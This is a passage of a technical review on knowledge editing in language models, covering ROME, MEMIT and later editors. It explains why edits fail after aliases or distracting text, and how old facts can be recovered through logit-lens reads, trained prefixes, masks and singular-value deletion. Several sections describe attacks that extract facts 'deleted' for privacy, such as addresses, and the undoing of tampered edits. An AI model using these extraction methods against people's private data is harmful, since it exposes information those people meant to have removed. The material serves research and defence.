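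In a two-dimensional example with $C = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.1)$, the edit's key $k_* = (1, 0.2)$ and a new key $k = (1, -0.1)$ point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.96. But $C^{-1}k_* = (1, 2)$, so the edit responds twice as strongly to the second component as to the first. The edit's own key scores $1 + 2 \times 0.2 = 1.4$, and the new key scores $1 - 2 \times 0.1 = 0.8$. The new key therefore gets $0.8/1.4$, or 57%, of the edit's effect on its own key. Without $C^{-1}$, it would get 94%.

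The small entry in $C$ means that keys rarely have a large component in the second direction. The formula relies on that direction because an edit that reacts to it disturbs few other facts, but a small difference there removes much of the edit's effect. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) suggests that keys mix features specific to one subject with features that many subjects share, such as being a proper noun. Rare directions are likely to contain what distinguishes Tim Cook from other people, but they can also reflect the text before his name, and the formula does not separate the two. Averaging over prefixes cancels only the variation that the prefixes contain, and ten tokens of random text contain little of what a long article would add.

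An edit with a 57% share can still produce the new answer, so the share is not a success rate. Suppose the old answer leads by 3 logits before the edit, the full change puts the new answer ahead by 5, and the effect is proportional to the share. The new answer then leads by about 1.6 logits at a 57% share, but trails by 0.6 at 30%. The distracting text that Niu and colleagues tested reduced the right answer's lead by about 3.1 logits. A reduction of that size would leave the new answer ahead after the full edit but put the old answer ahead at 57%. A partial match can therefore make an edit appear to work until something else in the prompt favors the old answer.

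### What MEMIT changes

MEMIT calculates one update for a whole batch of facts. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new facts' keys and the columns of $R$ are the changes intended for them, the update that Meng and colleagues derive for a layer is:

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\left(\lambda C + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

The number $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets the weight of old keys against new ones. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the matrix to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimizes the error. For a single fact in a single layer, the share becomes:

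$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{\lambda + k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Even the edit's own key now gets less than the full change. With $\lambda = 1$, the edit's key in the example gets 58% of the full change and the other key gets 33%, which is 57% as much. In GPT-J, where keys have 16,384 components, $k^\top C^{-1}k$ averages 16,384, so an average key would get about 52% of its intended change in one layer.

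MEMIT makes up part of this shortfall by editing several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the vector that layer 8 should produce. The target for layer 3 is a sixth of the required change, the target for layer 4 is a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8, where the target is all that remains. After editing each layer, MEMIT measures the keys and the gap again. If every layer delivered half of its target, the six together would deliver about 77% of the required change.

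This correction applies only to the edit prompt. A prompt with different keys may get too small a change at every layer, and MEMIT never measures that shortfall. Editing several layers does offer some protection when the keys mismatch at only one of them. This may partly explain why a Wikipedia passage did much less harm to MEMIT's edits than to ROME's in the tests by Ma and colleagues.

When facts are edited in a batch, each prompt also receives a mixture of the changes intended for other facts. Verma and colleagues edited facts in English, tested them in other languages, and compared the total size of these unwanted changes with that of the wanted ones. The unwanted changes were 4 to 5 times as large for German and 8 to 20 times as large for Hindi and Urdu.

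### The gap between intended and actual change

Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, call edits that fail to install the new fact UnderEdit, and attribute many of them to this gap. They made 1,000 CounterFact edits and measured the new answer's average perplexity (here, one divided by its probability), both with the intended vector placed directly in the network and after the weight update. They repeated the whole editing procedure on the edited model until the two averages differed by less than 1. The table shows results after the first and last pass, where success is the percentage of edits for which the new answer was the model's top choice.

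| Model and editor | Passes | Perplexity gap | Edit prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 1 → 4 | 11,360 → 0.47 | 79.0 → 99.7 | 22.0 → 35.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | 1 → 10 | 103,786 → 0.42 | 21.7 → 99.3 | 3.0 → 24.7 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 1 → 2 | 1.22 → 0.03 | 99.0 → 99.3 | 75.0 → 80.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, PMET | 1 → 2 | 3.32 → 0.09 | 94.3 → 95.3 | 68.3 → 70.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 1 → 2 | 199 → 4,664 | 91.7 → 14.3 | 70.3 → 9.7 |

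The largest gaps overstate the typical shortfall because a single edit can dominate the average. One edit whose new answer had a probability of one in ten million would add 10,000 to it. Still, repetition clearly helped GPT-2 XL, and most of the gain came from repeating the weight update, since the intended vectors changed little between passes. A second MEMIT pass ruined Llama-2-7B, however.

Four passes of MEMIT made nearly every edit to GPT-2 XL work on its own prompt, but 64% of paraphrases still failed. Repeating an edit enlarges the change at the stored key, but a paraphrase gets only the same fraction of that change as before. Excluding the model that MEMIT ruined, repeating the edit removed about 5% to 23% of paraphrase failures, so incomplete updates explain only a minority of them.

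### How far keys move

In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how wording and context change keys at layer 5 of Llama-2-7B. They took prompts for 100 CounterFact facts and either replaced the subject's name with one of ten alternatives written by GPT-4o-mini (such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia"), shuffled the name's tokens, or added 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text. They then divided $k^\top C^{-1}k_*$ by the subject's score against itself, $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$, to get the share of the edit that ROME applies to the altered prompt.

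Alternative names and shuffled tokens generally reduced the share from 1 to less than 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. After the unrelated text, the share ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. A separate test on 400 facts, edited one at a time, measured how often the new answer was the model's top choice. The table gives these percentages, averaged over the two halves of the robustness tests.

| Editor and dataset | Edit prompt | Alternative name | Shuffled name | Long unrelated text |
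|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | 100 | 62 | 13 | 90 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 99 | 73 | 31 | 93 |
| ROME, zsRE | 92 | 44 | 5 | 68 |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 89 | 54 | 13 | 72 |

The order of the columns matches the key measurements. The shuffled names are the least relevant test, because "ia Sloven" no longer names a country and there is no clear reason the edit should apply to it.

ROME's 62% on alternative names is surprisingly high if most of those names received less than 40% of the change, probably because the edits are much stronger than they need to be. Yan and colleagues found that a ROME edit makes the value vectors far longer, so even a small share of the change can outweigh the old answer. This extra strength also affects keys that should not trigger the edit. In 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text, they found a passage about basketball ending in "Kobe" that scored 3,899 against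 the key for Michael Jordan. An average key in this model would score about 11,000 against itself. If Jordan's key is typical, Kobe Bryant would receive about a third of any edit to Jordan, about as much as many of Jordan's own alternative names would.

The share also varies with the prefix. Park and colleagues found that a MEMIT edit moves the vectors a model produces for the same fact after different CHED prefixes further apart. The formula predicts this, because the edit adds the same long vector in different amounts. Park and colleagues also point out that MEMIT's own prefixes begin with stock words such as "The" or "Therefore" and barely affect the fact, so the edit is not optimized on distracting text.

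### Which failures come from the key?

Words after the subject cannot change its key, as with the negated prompts about Danielle Darrieux. The edit therefore makes exactly the same change in "Tim Cook works for" and "Tim Cook's employer is". If it works for one and fails for the other, the cause is how the rest of the network uses that change. "The company that employs Tim Cook is" puts new words before the name, so the name's key may also differ.

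This rule helps to sort the failures in earlier tests:

- An alias changes the subject's own tokens, so a poor key match is the most likely cause.
- A pronoun has a different key from the name, but the edit can still act on the name earlier in the passage. The model then has to fetch the new fact from there.
- A fill-in-the-blank sentence can change the key with the words before the subject, but not with the words after it.
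- A long prefix changes the key and may also supply evidence for the old answer.

A comparison of two studies suggests that the content of a long prefix often does more harm than key drift. In tests by Yan and colleagues, ROME kept about 90% of its CounterFact edits after 512 tokens of unrelated text. Ma and colleagues found that it kept only 55.7% after a passage of roughly 400 tokens about the subject. On zsRE, it kept 68% after the unrelated text and 20.9% after the related passage. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies scored answers differently and a related passage might also move the key further.

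Some edits fail even though the editor changed the intended token. In one trace by Meng and colleagues, the word "Windows" leads GPT-2 XL to recall Microsoft as the maker of Windows Media Player. ROME would edit the fact at "Player", so the model could still retrieve Microsoft from "Windows" through its later attention heads.

Verma and colleagues tested whether a better key match is enough. They edited facts in Llama-3.1-8B in English, using ROME at layer 20, and asked about those facts in four other languages. They then trained the model to give translations of the same subject similar internal vectors, and repeated the test. Success in the table means only that the new answer was more probable than the old one.

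| Language | Share before training | Share after | Success before, % | Success after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 | 0.86 | 72.6 | 61.2 |
| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.58 | 33.6 | 39.5 |
| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.62 | 49.6 | 50.2 |
| Urdu | 0.02 | 0.52 | 46.7 | 59.2 |

The share rose sharply in every language, but success rose clearly in only two and fell in German. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the value that the edit writes. They calculated the change that an edit in each target language would have written, and found that the part perpendicular to the English change was about nine-tenths as long as the English change. Sending more of the English change through cannot supply this perpendicular part.

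Both pieces of evidence have weaknesses. Before the training, ROME succeeded on only 50.8% of CounterFact prompts even in English, about chance level, so there was little success to transfer. Two optimizations can also find vectors that point in different directions but produce the same answer. The size of the mismatch predicted lost success only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.22. Still, the experiment shows that the share can rise a lot without a reliable gain in success.

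### Does it matter where the fact is stored?

An edit might also be fragile because it changes the wrong part of the network. Meng and colleagues argued that their editor, ROME, acts where facts are stored. On GPT-2 XL, ROME worked best at the subject's last token, and its success on paraphrases peaked at layer 18, within the range that causal tracing had highlighted.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* found almost no link, fact by fact, between where causal tracing locates a fact and which layers can be edited successfully. Tracing placed many of GPT-J's facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but ROME still averaged above 96% on the edit prompt at every layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, probably because the last layer did so badly, and adding the tracing results raised this to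 only 94.8%. The conclusion also held for paraphrases. Even when the researchers redesigned the editing task to resemble causal tracing, the tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation.

These findings can both be right, since a method may point to good layers on average but miss the best layer for a particular fact. The paper's explanation is that layers add to a running sum, so a strong change in one can override what several others contribute. According to the paper, tracing was still useful for choosing the subject's last token.

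*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still describes MEMIT's layers as the ones that causal tracing identifies, while Verma and colleagues separate the layer where an editor writes from the place where a fact is stored. They also checked whether a poor choice of layer caused the mismatch they found between the English and target-language changes. For each of 82 facts, they picked the layer where this mismatch was smallest, using information a real editor would not have. The perpendicular part shrank by 0.09 to 0.14 but was still 0.77 to 0.80 times the length of the English change. The best layer varied widely from fact to fact.

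The choice of layer could still affect how robust an edit is. If later layers keep adding the old answer, an edit in an early layer has to outweigh them in every prompt, but it is optimized to do so only on the edit prompt after short prefixes. An edit closer to those later layers might hold up better after a long passage, even if it did no better on a short prompt. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* used short English prompts, so its results can't confirm or rule this out.

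## Where does the old fact remain inside an edited model?

If an edited model reverts to "Apple" when the prompt doesn't contain the word, the answer must come from the weights. ROME changes only one matrix, so the old fact could remain in many other parts of the model. Researchers have looked for it by reading intermediate layers, removing parts of the edited model, and searching for inputs that bring it back.

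### Reading a removed answer from intermediate layers

In an early privacy study, *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) asked whether editing could delete a fact such as a person's address. They used ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, making it answer "dummy" to a question it had previously answered correctly. They then tried to recover the old answer within 20 guesses.

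Two of the attacks used the logit lens. One collected the most probable words at several intermediate layers, and the other collected the words whose probability rose or fell most from one layer to the next. A third attack only sampled answers to automatically generated paraphrases of the question, so it needed no access to the model's internals.

After ROME edits on CounterFact, logit-lens attacks recovered the old answer for up to 38% of the facts, and paraphrased prompts recovered it for 29%. A single guess was enough for 18%. After MEMIT edits, attacks recovered 73% of the old answers on CounterFact and 89% on zsRE. The best defense flattened the word probabilities at intermediate layers during the edit. With ROME on CounterFact, this cut the success rate of logit-lens attacks to 2.4% or less, but the paraphrase attack still worked 28% of the time.

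Patil and colleagues also tested ordinary edits, which insert CounterFact's false answer instead of "dummy". After ROME edits, the logit-lens attacks recovered the old answer in more than 99% of cases. This may be weak evidence that the model still stores the old answer, because an edit from Apple to Amazon could raise the probability of every large technology company at intermediate layers, and the attacks' 20 guesses cover much of a small category such as continents. On zsRE, the same attacks recovered the old answer in 21% and 45% of cases. Testing the attacks on facts the model never knew would show how much guessing contributes, but the experiment used only facts the model knew.

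### How a prefix brings the old answer back

Xie and colleagues, whose prefixes caused many edited models to revert, also traced what those prefixes do inside the network. They ran each edited model on the edit prompt with and without a prefix. They then repeated the run without the prefix, replacing the vector at one token in one layer with the corresponding vector from the prefixed run, and recorded how the final probabilities changed.

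At the subject's last token, the swap had an effect mainly in early layers, where it made the new answer less probable. At the prompt's last token, it had an effect in later layers, where it made the old answer more probable than the new one.

The logit lens helps explain the early effect. In roughly layers 5 to 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding a prefix to the prompt made the new answer less probable at the subject's last token. The old answer still ranked below it, so the prefix had weakened the new fact there without restoring the old one. One likely reason is that the prefix changes the subject's key, so the edit has less effect.

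The old answer enters later, through some attention blocks in the upper layers, such as the one in layer 27. These blocks made it more probable at the last token, while the MLPs made it less probable. When Xie and colleagues switched off these attention blocks and repeated the swap, the old answer no longer overtook the new one. They then switched off only the individual heads whose output favored the old answer. The table shows average probabilities in percent on prompts with a prefix, before and after they switched off these heads.

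| Model and editor | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ROME | 57.2 → 35.6 | 16.5 → 20.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT | 56.9 → 37.4 | 15.7 → 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ROME | 57.8 → 36.5 | 11.8 → 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT | 57.5 → 32.4 | 12.2 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, ROME | 55.7 → 40.0 | 14.0 → 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, MEMIT | 55.0 → 37.3 | 13.8 → 22.2 |

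The old answer stayed ahead in all six cases, so these heads account for only part of the reversion. In a finer test, the researchers split each head's output into directions, called singular vectors, and removed the 10% that contributed most to the old answer. This lowered the old answer's probability by 8 to 13 percentage points. The selected directions produced the old answer far more often than the new one when read through the logit lens, but this result is partly circular because the researchers had chosen them for favoring the old answer.

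The experiment shows a route by which the old answer reaches the end of the prompt, but not whether the heads recall that answer or copy it from the prefix. Repeating the analysis with passages that never mention the old answer would help settle this.

### One mask that undoes many edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for something that edits to different facts have in common. If each edit worked in its own way, no single change to the weights should undo them all.

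Their mask is a grid of zeros and ones, the same size as the edited matrix, and multiplying the two entry by entry sets some weights to zero and keeps the others. For ROME, they trained one mask on 3,000 single edits, each with its own edited copy of the matrix, while the rest of the model stayed fixed. They trained it to put the old answer well ahead of the new one and keep the model's output close to the original's, with a penalty for removing more than about 10% of the weights. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits in one batch and masked only the last edited layer.

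The table shows results on edits that were not used to train the masks. The last column is the share of prompts where the masked model's most probable next word matched the original model's.

| Editor and model | Weights removed, % | Old answer preferred, % | Same top word, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
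| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer at most 7.2% of the time. On ROME edits of ten kinds of relation that were absent from its training, the mask restored the preference for the old answer in 77% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 59% for Llama 3.2. The mask is the same for every fact, so it can't be supplying the answers for facts it wasn't trained on.

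Chance is about 50% on this comparison score, so 59% is a weak result. The higher scores are better than they look, because even unedited models don't always prefer the true answer. The unedited Llama-2-7B-chat preferred it for only about five in six CounterFact records, so 82% may be close to full restoration.

To see how the mask works, Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much each block adds to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the edited layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55, and the attention blocks in later layers then added much more than usual. In Llama 3.2, the attention increase came mainly in layers 19 to 21. The MLPs after the edited layer behaved much as they do for unedited facts. The mask removed both the spike at the edited layer and the extra attention contribution. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits succeed by "hijacking attention",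 while the MLPs continue to encode the old fact.

"Hijacking" may be too strong a word. Attention also carries the answer from the subject to the end of the prompt for ordinary facts, so the edit may be sending an unusually strong signal along the normal route. The mask weakens that signal, so attention has less to carry, whatever role it plays in making the edit work.

The best evidence that edits need these weights is that applying the mask while ROME computed new edits cut their success rate from 98% to 38%. But more than a third of the edits still worked, and the paper reports no comparison with a random mask of the same size. As in Wang and colleagues' attention experiment, extra attention seems to make editing easier without being essential to every edit.

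The trained mask also covers many weights that the edit depends on but barely changed, so it does more than subtract the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the edits had changed the masked weights only about a tenth as much as they changed weights on average. A simpler method, which set to zero the 30% of weights that the edit changed most, restored the preference for the old answer in more than 90% of cases. The trained mask needs fewer weights because it targets those the edit depends on.

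### How an edited answer builds up across layers

Edited facts also look different from learned ones as they pass through the network. *STEAM* (Jeong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,000 CounterFact edits with facts the model already knew and whose answer was the same. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to London, one such fact is that Big Ben is in London. The paper applied the logit lens at the last token of each prompt.

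The probability of "London" rose gradually from layer to layer for learned facts, but for edited facts it rose sharply from the middle layers and soon leveled off. The vectors for edited facts also followed a different path from those for learned facts with the same answer. Jeong and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut that produces the new answer without the model's usual recall process.

Inflated probabilities explain some of the contrast, because a curve that ends near 100% has to climb more steeply than one that ends near 50%. A fairer test would stop each edit as soon as the new answer becomes the top choice. Jeong and colleagues also tried to correct the separate path by guiding edited vectors towards those of learned facts. On GPT-J, this raised ROME's score on questions that require reasoning from the edit, but only from 32.4% to 37.0%. Either the separate path causes few of the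 failures on these questions or the correction is too weak.

Cao and colleagues also found that attention in the middle and later layers contributes most of the shift towards the new answer, in both GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B. But in their analysis, attention blocks and MLPs both work against the old answer in the middle layers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the MLPs behave as they did before the edit. The two studies measured contributions differently, and it remains unclear whether an edit merely outweighs the old answer or also reduces the support for it.

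### Undoing edits without the original model

Anyone who has the original weights can undo an edit by restoring them. It is more informative to try this with only the edited model. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces ordered from largest to smallest:

$$\hat W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

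A ROME edit adds a single piece of this kind to the matrix. If that piece is large enough to dominate, it should be among the first few pieces, and deleting those should remove the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece had almost the same direction as the edit (cosine similarity 0.98), and deleting it restored the original output in 87% of cases. In the Llama model, the edit was spread over several pieces.

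The table shows the best results for single ROME edits, in percent.

| Model | Pieces deleted | Original output returns | New answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

The method needs no information about the edited fact. However, the score compares only the first word of the output, which often isn't the fact. For example, one edit made Tim Tebow a soccer player. The original model continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets", and the repaired model wrote "for the New York Jets". Both begin with "for", so this counts as a success. The scores therefore show that the original behavior returns, but they overstate how often the old fact returns. The last column of the mask experiment has the same weakness.

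Because a model may contain both useful and harmful edits, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to remove chosen edits and keep the others. Their method learns which entries of the top singular vectors to shrink, given the subjects and relations of the edits to remove. They made 100 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B and tried to reverse 50 of them. With ROME, agreement with the original model's next word rose from 28% to 76% on the facts targeted for reversal, and the output stayed the same for 84% of the other edits. AlphaEdit's edits were harder to separate. Agreement rose from 26% to 50%, and the output stayed the same for only 57% of the other edits.

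This suggests that different ROME edits occupy fairly separate parts of the matrix. But Jiang and colleagues also tried simply editing the chosen facts again, towards an estimate of the original output. On the same model and dataset, that reversed about as many edits and left more of the other edits intact. Reversing chosen edits successfully is therefore only modest evidence about where each edit is stored.

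Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) also use re-editing in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*. They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and then applied a revert operation. Most models stayed stable, with occasional collapses after ROME edits. They define reversal as the return of the original behavior, regardless of the weights. A new edit that inserts the old answer would restore that behavior even if the first edit had completely erased the old fact, so this kind of reversal can't show that the fact survived.

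### Recovering the old answer with the weights unchanged

Masking or deleting parts of a model changes the model being examined. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) changed only the input. They trained 16 vectors, placed before every question, on 1,000 edited facts and their old answers, then tested the same vectors on 1,000 other edited facts. The editing methods included MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and the models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 (8B).

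On average, the prefix restored the original model's top prediction for 80% of the new facts. With MEMIT on Llama 3, it restored 84%, compared with 62% for the mask method. The prefix consists of trained vectors that don't correspond to words, so a user couldn't type it. An automatic search for a prefix of real tokens restored 49%.

This is better evidence than reversal that the old fact remains available to the edited model, because the edit stays in place. The prefix may work by changing the subject's key so that the edit has less effect. It may also improve recall in general. When Baser and colleagues trained prefixes for unedited models, the rate of correct answers rose by 54% in relative terms, so some of the recovery may not be specific to edited facts. Either way, the particular answers must come from the weights, except those the prefix gets right by favoring common answers.

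### Suppression or erasure?

Most of these studies conclude that editing suppresses the old fact instead of erasing it. This is almost certainly right for ROME and MEMIT, but the design of these methods already makes it likely. Both add a change to a few matrices and leave the others unchanged. Recall normally draws on many layers, and the edit doesn't remove what those layers contribute.

It is still unclear how much influence the old fact keeps while the edit is in place. Reversal experiments can't show this because they remove the edit first. Readings of intermediate layers and trained prefixes are more informative, but both need a better baseline. A researcher could match facts the model knew before the edit with facts about similar subjects that it didn't know, edit both sets, and try to recover the original answers with the same method. The recovery rate for the unknown facts would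 measure guessing, and subtracting it from the rate for the known facts would show how much of the recovery came from memory.

Even if an edit completely erased the stored link between Harry Potter and his school, the model might still give the old answer, because it could deduce the school from his house.

### Does a hidden fact matter if no ordinary prompt reveals it?

Ordinary prompts often reveal the old fact in models edited with current methods. In tests by Ma and colleagues, related Wikipedia passages revealed it. The paraphrase attack on GPT-J required only repeated questions.

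Suppose a better editing method left a trace of the old fact that only 16 specially trained vectors could recover. If the edit was meant to correct an outdated fact, the trace would hardly matter to users, who would get the new answer however they asked. It might matter later if further training weakened the edit, because the model could then go back to giving the old answer.

Edits meant to protect privacy have to meet a stricter standard. If the fact is someone's address and the model's weights are public, an attacker can try to recover it by training a prefix or inspecting the intermediate layers, and needs to succeed only once. Patil and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to check several guesses, as with a password, so an answer hidden among 20 candidates is not safe. When an edit is harmful, it helps that the old fact can be recovered, because a defender who receives the tampered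 model may be able to remove the false fact without a copy of the original model.

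## Which training and editing techniques make edits hold across contexts?

ROME and MEMIT optimize each edit on a single prompt, preceded at most by short, generic prefixes. Most remedies change either the value the edit writes, the key that triggers it, or the loss used to compute the value. Others train the model further after the edit, or finetune it on ordinary text instead of using the edit formula.

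### Values that work after distracting text

Park and colleagues designed CoRE to withstand the prefixes in CHED, their benchmark of distracting sentences. CoRE keeps MEMIT's update formula but replaces the stock prefixes used to find the value with ones built from the subject, the old answer and the new answer. If an edit for "Tim Cook" changes "Apple" to "Amazon", for example, a prefix might combine "Tim Cook" and "Apple". The optimizer then has to find a value that produces "Amazon" even after text that suggests "Apple".

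A value could still fit each of these prefixes in a different way, so CoRE adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\left\lVert h_i^{\ell}-h_j^{\ell}\right\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the model's internal vector at layer $\ell$ after prefix $i$, $L$ is the number of layers in the sum, $D$ is the length of the vectors, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the vector at each of these layers is the same after every prefix.

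The table shows results, in percent, for 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An edit succeeds if the new answer appears within 50 tokens and the old one does not.

| Text before the edit prompt | MEMIT | CoRE, prefixes only | CoRE, prefixes and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 92.7 | 92.4 |
| Names the subject | 86.4 | 87.7 | 89.0 |
| Names the old answer | 46.4 | 49.8 | 55.4 |
| Word related to the subject | 82.2 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
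| Word related to the old answer | 72.7 | 80.1 | 83.1 |

When the prefix contains a word related to the old answer, MEMIT loses 18 points and CoRE loses nine. CoRE helps much less when the prefix names the old answer itself, where it loses 37 points and MEMIT loses 44. One would expect the opposite, because the prefixes used to train CoRE contain the old answer but not the related words. Copying is a likely reason. Later attention heads can copy "basketball" from the prefix to the end of the prompt without going through the edited layers, and a better value at "Jordan" does not prevent this.

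CoRE also helps when the distracting sentence comes from the user. After a word related to the old answer, a model edited with CoRE gave the new answer within ten tokens 84.9% of the time, compared with 73.9% for MEMIT. On zsRE questions with no prefix, the gain was little more than a point. CoRE's side effects appear similar to MEMIT's. Specificity fell from 48.1% before editing to 34.7% with MEMIT and 34.8% with CoRE.

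### A separate pathway for keys

Yan and colleagues leave the value alone and correct the keys. Their Robust Edit Pathway places a small trained network, called an adapter, in front of the edited matrix. It turns each key $k$ into:

$$\hat k = k + g(k)\,p(k)$$

The gate $g(k)$ controls whether the correction $p(k)$ applies to a given token. If the gate's value is below 0.9, the key passes through unchanged.

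For an edit about Slovenia, training moves the keys for names such as "Republic of Slovenia" towards the stored key $k_*$. If $k_s$ is the key for one of these variants, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left|\frac{\hat k_s^\top C^{-1}k_*}{\lVert \hat k_s\rVert}\right| + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(\hat k_*, k_*)$$

The first term rewards a close match with the stored key, which determines how much of the edit the variant receives. Yan and colleagues divide by the length of $\hat k_s$ because the adapter otherwise learned to raise the match by lengthening the key. The second term, a mean squared error, keeps the stored key in place. The absolute value is a weakness, because a strongly negative match lowers the loss as much as a positive one but would push the model away from the new answer.

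The adapter trained on half of the test prompts for each fact. The table shows how often the new answer was the model's top choice before and after adding the pathway, for single CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B.

| Editor and test | Prompts used in training | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, alternative name | 61.0 → 88.0 | 62.6 → 75.5 |
| ROME, shuffled name | 13.0 → 59.9 | 13.7 → 28.7 |
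| ROME, long unrelated text | 89.8 → 91.7 | 89.8 → 91.3 |
| MEMIT, alternative name | 73.3 → 89.9 | 73.4 → 84.4 |
| MEMIT, shuffled name | 30.0 → 58.9 | 32.0 → 45.2 |
| MEMIT, long unrelated text | 92.3 → 93.6 | 94.3 → 94.2 |

With ROME, the gain on held-out alternative names was 13 points, about half the gain on names used to train the adapter. The paper's headline improvement of 66.4 points comes from EMMET on shuffled names from the training half, and EMMET gained 26 points on held-out shuffled names. The held-out prompts are of the same three kinds as the training prompts and concern the same subjects, so they don't test how well the pathway works in a new kind of context. Long text left little room for improvement because it was unrelated to the fact, and a passage about the subject would be a harder test.

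The method lowered specificity on CounterFact by less than two points on Llama-2-7B, but on Qwen2-7B specificity fell by 5 points with ROME, 8 with MEMIT and 16 with EMMET. Some loss is expected because the keys of similar people lie close together, so a pathway that covers more of Michael Jordan's names may also cover Kobe Bryant. The method also requires extra training for each edit, and Yan and colleagues tested it only with one edit at a time.

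### Removing what subjects have in common

SUIT, a later editor from Park and colleagues, restricts both the key and the value. The researchers collected keys for 10,000 subjects and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that dominate them, which mostly represent features that many subjects share. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, the new key is:

$$k' = k - UU^\top k$$

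For the value, SUIT learns two directions of length 1. Moving along $w_1$ should favor the new answer, and moving along $w_2$ should favor the old one. The edit swaps how far the model's vector $h$ extends along each, by adding:

$$\delta = (h^\top w_2 - h^\top w_1)(w_1 - w_2)$$

If $h$ extends 5 units along the Apple direction and 1 along the Amazon direction, the edit is meant to swap those lengths to 1 and 5. When the two directions are perpendicular, this swap is a reflection, so it changes the direction of $h$ without making it longer. ROME's edits, by contrast, make the value much longer. The loss falls as the new answer becomes more probable, and it includes a penalty, $\lambda(w_1^\top w_2)^2$, to keep the directions close to perpendicular.

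The table shows SUIT's scores on CHED. The first row comes from the paper's main experiment, which made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in batches of 100. The CHED rows probably use the same setup.

| Text before the edit prompt | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 97.3 | 99.7 |
| Names the old answer | 73.6 | 88.6 | 92.0 |
| Word related to the old answer | 70.4 | 87.9 | 91.2 |
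| Average of all six kinds | 74.5 | 91.0 | 93.7 |

SUIT scores highest when a prefix names the old answer, but mainly because it also scores higher without the prefix. The prefix lowers SUIT's score by about eight points and AlphaEdit's by about nine. This small difference is consistent with another of the paper's measurements. When the researchers kept the subject and changed the text before it, only about 13% of the resulting change in the key (measured as squared distance) lay in the part that SUIT removes, so the new key still varies with context.

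These scores can't be compared with CoRE's, although they look far better. When the prefix names the old answer, MEMIT scores 73.6% in the SUIT paper and 46.4% in the CoRE paper. SUIT's scoring seems to check only that the new answer is the model's top choice, so it would not penalize a model that later reverts to the old answer. The papers may also have batched the edits differently.

SUIT's clearest benefit is that it disturbs other facts less. Its specificity in the main experiment was 74.2%, compared with 31.0% for AlphaEdit. Preparing the shared directions takes about 100 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, once per model. The restriction may also hurt performance as edits accumulate. After 5,000 edits, SUIT's generalization was 58.2%, below AlphaEdit's 69.4%, although its efficacy was still higher.

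### Imitating a model that has read the fact

An unedited model can usually apply a new fact sensibly if the fact is in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues use this as a template for editing in Learn the Inference (LTI), which they proposed alongside the EVOKE benchmark. They run the unedited model on the edit prompt with the new fact in front of it, then optimize the value so that the edited model behaves similarly without the fact in view. The loss has three parts:

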